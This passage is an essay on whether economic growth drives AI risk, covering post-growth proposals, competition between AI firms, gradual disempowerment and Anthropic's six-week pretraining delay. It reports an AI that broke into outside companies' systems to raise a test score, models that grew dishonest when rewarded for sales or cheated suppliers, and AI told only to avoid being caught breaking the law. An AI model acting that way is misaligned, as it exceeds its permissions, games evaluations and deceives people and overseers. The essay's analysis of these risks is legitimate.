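The theorem prover shows why the fear of indifferent AI does not depend on a premise about growth. It depends on developers building systems that pursue goals more effectively than people can, and failing at alignment, which means getting the systems' aims to match what people intend. It also assumes that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off help with almost any goal, and that people will not be able to stop a system that does these things. All of this could hold in a country whose GDP had not risen for fifty years, and the valley could then disappear even though nobody had undervalued it.

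A recent incident involved a small version of this problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how AI broke into the systems of outside companies, including the AI firm Hugging Face, in pursuit of a higher score on a cybersecurity test rather than sales or expansion.

Growth can still affect the risk from advanced AI. Companies chasing revenue may release systems before they understand them. But growth also pays for safety research, and MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that societies seem to invest more in safety as incomes rise, because richer people will pay more to avoid a catastrophe. Governments can also rush for reasons unrelated to growth. The United States and the centrally planned Soviet Union both hurried to build atomic bombs because they feared their enemies.

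### Would a post-growth economy build safer AI?

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), by O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, is the fullest attempt to connect the case against growth with AI risk. They belong to the post-growth movement, which wants rich countries to aim for well-being, fairness and sustainability instead of higher GDP. They argue that developers can hardly align AI with human values in an economy that is not aligned with those values. Building very capable AI in an economy devoted to endless growth, they write, would mean "training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal".

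But an economy's goal does not automatically become the goal of the systems it produces. Developers train language models to predict text, please raters and complete tasks, not to raise GDP. Commercial aims can still affect training. When El and Zou rewarded models for winning customers, dishonesty rose, though only slightly in most of their sales tests.

O'Neill and colleagues present data on how fast AI is advancing, on five forecasts of its effect on GDP, and on 417 occupations. None of these data compare the safety of AI built in growth-seeking economies with that of AI built in others, and there may not yet be a post-growth economy to compare with. O'Neill and colleagues therefore argue for a link between growth and danger without having tested it.

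Data on jobs are relevant to moral goods. In estimates from 2013, the jobs most exposed to automation tended to be less satisfying. By 2023 that relationship had weakened or reversed, because language models can do some of the work of teachers and therapists. If employers replace these workers to save money, the workers could lose jobs they find meaningful, and their students and patients could lose care from another person.

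O'Neill and colleagues also want AI to satisfice, which means meeting several minimum standards and limits at once without pushing any single aim to the extreme. A system told to keep everyone fed within a limit on energy use would have less reason to cover the Earth with strawberry fields than one told to maximise output. But a badly aligned system might meet both targets by reducing the number of people, or it might gather ever more resources to make sure it never missed a target. Satisficing could help, but it would not solve the technical problem. The scenario that O'Neill and colleagues use to illustrate their standards covers AI's effects on health, education, jobs, equality and the environment, but not on beauty.

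They would also turn the leading AI companies into non-profits or place them under public or international control. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 but added a profit-making arm in 2019 to raise the money it needed to keep up. This suggests that changing one developer's legal form achieves little while its rivals stay the same. International control would address this problem better, but a single country that adopted post-growth policies would still have to worry about its neighbours, as Mill recognised when he made an exception for defence.

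The most convincing part of the argument is that companies seeking profit and racing each other have reasons to skimp on safety. That is a case for regulating competition between AI developers, and someone who favours economic growth could accept it.

### Owners who want only growth

The fear of narrow-minded owners relies on the case against growth more than the other fears do. *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, quotes a 2023 essay in which Chiang compares AI to the consulting firm McKinsey, which companies hire to help cut costs. Chiang asks how to keep AI from serving as "capital's willing executioners". The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whom O'Neill and colleagues quote, expects rich people to use AI to replace workers, and blames "the capitalist system" rather than AI.

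Obedient AI would remove a check on company owners. Today a company needs employees, and they bring their own values to work. An engineer might refuse to drain a stream, and a clerk might tell a newspaper about the plan. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same point about dictators, who currently rely on supporters who could abandon them. A dictator with an automated army would not have to worry about soldiers refusing to fire on a crowd.

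There is less evidence that the owners would want only growth. Surveys find that richer people are, if anything, slightly more helpful than poorer people, and many owners spend heavily on art and charity. Too much power is also dangerous in the hands of people who dislike growth. A ruler devoted to opera, for example, might flatten the valley to build an opera house. The fear therefore depends at least as much on who controls AI as on what their society values.

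A more modest version has better support. Owners often ignore how their decisions affect people who can't make them pay for the effects, as with the plain façade, and animals, as with the caged hens. Obedient AI could help owners carry out such decisions faster and find more gaps in the rules. Governments could use AI to close those gaps, but only if they wanted to.

### Kind owners in a race

Competition could destroy the valley even if everybody had good intentions and every AI system obeyed. It also takes from Bostrom's tireless workers what makes life worth living. Shulman answered that kind people can compete just as hard and enjoy the results later. Several writers have asked what would happen if companies run by AI competed in this way much sooner.

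In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) assumed that engineers had solved the technical problem of alignment and that governments barely interfered with markets. He reasoned that companies grow by keeping part of their earnings, so those that pay less in wages, in taxes and to their owners will outgrow the others.

Suppose two companies each have £200 million invested and earn £20 million a year after paying for wages, taxes and worn-out machines. One gives half of this to its owners and grows by 5% a year. The other keeps all of it and grows by 10%. After 15 years the second company is twice as large as the first. Pueyo thought this process would eventually push wages down to subsistence and payments to owners to nothing. Companies would then mostly buy from one another, and their growth would serve no purpose. He compared owners in such an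 economy to parasites living off an organism that doesn't need them.

Pueyo's conclusion follows largely from his assumptions that companies face almost no political limits and have almost unlimited technology. A company can also keep its earnings without impoverishing its owners. Amazon paid no dividends for decades, but its shareholders grew rich because the company grew and they could sell their shares. Owners would lose out only if they also lost the power to sell, vote or give orders. Pueyo saw some hope in his result, because if even the rich are in danger, they have a reason to support change.

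Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gave an early account of how competition might shape AI systems themselves. One company might tell its AI not to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival tells its AI only to avoid being caught. The second system has more options, so it will do better whenever breaking the law helps. Companies will copy whatever works, and new generations of software could appear within minutes of each other. Hendrycks concluded that selfish systems would crowd out unselfish ones even if some developers built AI that cared about people.

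People choose which systems to copy, however, so the process is closer to breeding dogs than to evolution in the wild. Buyers generally want software they can trust, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an open market to favour honest and reliable models. But a buyer may want an assistant that is honest with them and not mind if it deceives others. For example, the models that cheated suppliers in Vending-Bench were trying to make money for the business they ran.

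Breeding can also be cruel. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that chickens bred for meat now grow about four times faster than they did in the 1950s, and have no say in this. If some future AI systems can suffer, their owners will have a similar reason to shape them for productivity, and perhaps to train them to deny having feelings. Customers could not easily check whether the systems were suffering, just as they could not with the hens.

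A country that gave such systems legal protection, or kept strict environmental rules, might grow more slowly than one that did neither. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two ways its values could then lose ground. The country might keep its standards and lose influence, or lower them to keep up. Both can happen only if ethics and growth really conflict. Where honesty attracts customers or clean air keeps workers healthy, competition can reward a country for behaving well.

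### An economy without customers

Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) takes this fear to its extreme. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers want to drive their children to football. Then software replaces the inventor and the chief executive, and robots replace the workers. An automated investment fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into lorries that carry materials to other automated companies. Such an economy could build mines, factories and spaceships for centuries without benefiting anyone.

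Scott Alexander then argued against his own scenario. People founded the first companies to sell things to other people, and later companies exist to supply the earlier ones. An automated fund still has to get its money from somebody, so there should always be a human shareholder and a human customer at the end of the chain. A closed loop would have to arise by accident. For example, one company might trade mining robots for another's steel, and the two might keep expanding after everyone else had stopped caring about either.

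A long chain of companies could also drift away from what people want. Suppose a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from its final customers, and each layer spends 1% of what it receives on something the next layer does not need. Only 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the effort would reach the customers. Scott Alexander describes a real case in which two pricing programs drove the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million before people noticed. He doubted that the world would end up with such an economy, because he expected superintelligence to arrive too suddenly for one to develop first.

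### Why past growth may be a poor guide

People therefore have to lose their influence over the economy before competition can make it pointless. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how people could lose that influence without a rebellion by AI or a plot by its owners. Growth has served human tastes partly because companies and governments needed people. Consumers account for around 70% of spending in the American economy, and about 60% of its income goes to labour. A company that ignores what people like loses customers and staff. A government that lets its citizens fall ill or stay ignorant collects less tax and has a weaker army.

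If AI can do nearly all the work, these pressures weaken. People can still vote, strike or boycott, but a strike has little effect on a factory that runs without workers, as does a boycott on a company that sells mainly to other companies. The table shows how total wages would change if output rose and labour's share of it fell.

| Output compared with today | Share of output paid as wages | Total wages compared with today |
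|---|---|---|
| The same | 60% | The same |
| 10 times | 20% | 3.3 times |
| 10 times | 3% | Half |
| 100 times | 3% | 5 times |

In the last row, people who live on wages are five times richer on average, but whoever receives the other 97% can easily outbid them for anything scarce. They could afford as much recorded music as they liked and still lose the valley to a data centre. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The disempowerment would be absolute if competition for land and energy made food and housing unaffordable. GDP could rise quickly in either case, so a government that judged itself by growth would see no problem. Kennedy's complaint about GDP would then be much more serious than in 1968.

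Human art could flourish and still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have new tools and wider audiences for their art but little power over the countries around them. They also suggest that harmful ideas used to be limited because an idea that ruined its believers eventually had no one left to spread it. AI systems could keep spreading such an idea without human believers.

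This argument weakens much of the evidence about markets and character. The Ethiopian herders who lived near a market were more cooperative, but they traded with people whose business they needed. The growing democracies that Benjamin Friedman studied became more tolerant while they depended on their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. An economy that didn't need people might not have the same effects. Most of the evidence against growth also comes from economies run by people, so the same caution applies to it.

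Some existing cases partly test these fears. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens' taxes less, and many of them are undemocratic, though several provide generous public services. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive when a government needs its people less. Children and many retired people do no paid work, but others look after them out of affection and because the law requires it. Farm animals have no votes or money, and people who care about them give them real but limited protection. People who owned shares in the automated economy would be in a stronger position than any of these groups, at least while the law still protected their property.

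Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to hand decisions to AI because those that keep humans in charge will fall behind. Their argument would apply even if nobody undervalued beauty. A growth-oriented society would probably adopt AI faster and be slower to notice the loss of human control, so the case against growth provides some support for their fear, but the argument depends mainly on competition.

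### What abundance could buy

AI could also create enough wealth to fund more beauty and care than any society has ever had. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI might produce a century of technological progress in a decade. Over the past century, technology raised average incomes by about 1% a year, enough to multiply them by 2.7 in a hundred years, and robot labour could add far more. They expect people to spend some of this wealth on travel, leisure, and music and art made for each person.

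If the owner's willingness to pay for the façade responded to income as willingness to pay for natural beauty does, with an elasticity of 0.63, a 2.7-fold rise in income would increase the façade's value to the owner from £40,000 to about £75,000. That is more than its original cost of £60,000, so the owner would build it without a grant. Robot carvers could also lower the cost.

AI might also address some of the reasons markets neglect beauty and kindness. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI brokers that find and arrange deals people now miss. Such brokers could negotiate with all 25 neighbours for almost nothing, though each neighbour would still have a reason to let the others pay. On the egg farm, AI could watch all day to see how workers handled the hens, which an inspector can't do, and customers would then know which farmers were kind.

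The effect on human care is harder to predict. If machines took most other jobs, the cost disease could reverse. Nurses' time might become cheap compared with other things, but only because nurses would have few other jobs to choose from. This would help patients but hurt nurses who had no other income. O'Neill and colleagues propose using the wealth from AI to guarantee everyone a job, including work that markets undervalue, such as mental health support and restoring nature. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI can already offer patience and affection to people who get too little from others, but warn that it could learn to exploit human weaknesses more effectively than social media does.

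AI can't make another valley, and none of these benefits will reach people who have no share in the new wealth. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that a few people might take most of it. So the hopeful case and the fear of disempowerment can start from the same forecast of rapid growth, but they differ over whether people will keep enough income and political power to decide what the growth is for.

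### Six weeks of restraint

AI developers are already competing under conditions like those that worry Hendrycks. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways for everyone to slow down together. Anthropic had suggested something similar a month earlier. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company said a pause would last only if the leading companies joined and could show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic was sincere.

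Anthropic did slow down a little on its own. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building it, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff moved to such projects.

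Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. A delay at one company may do little to slow the field, because rivals keep working and Anthropic's own researchers can still use the models they already have.

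A rule that applied to every new model could achieve more. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126.

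Anthropic's position resembles that of the traders who knew somebody else would cancel the donation if they refused. Most of those traders gave in, but Anthropic accepted a delay, so competition had not removed all restraint. The delay could also reduce the danger from an indifferent AI, whatever other companies do, if the extra work makes Anthropic's next model less likely to pursue aims of its own. But six weeks at one company gives the rest of society little extra time to prepare.

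Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Lifland would prefer to pause as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China, because the American lead over China is much shorter than the time he thinks is needed. Their disagreement is largely about how to deal with a rival power, and it would remain even if neither country cared about GDP.
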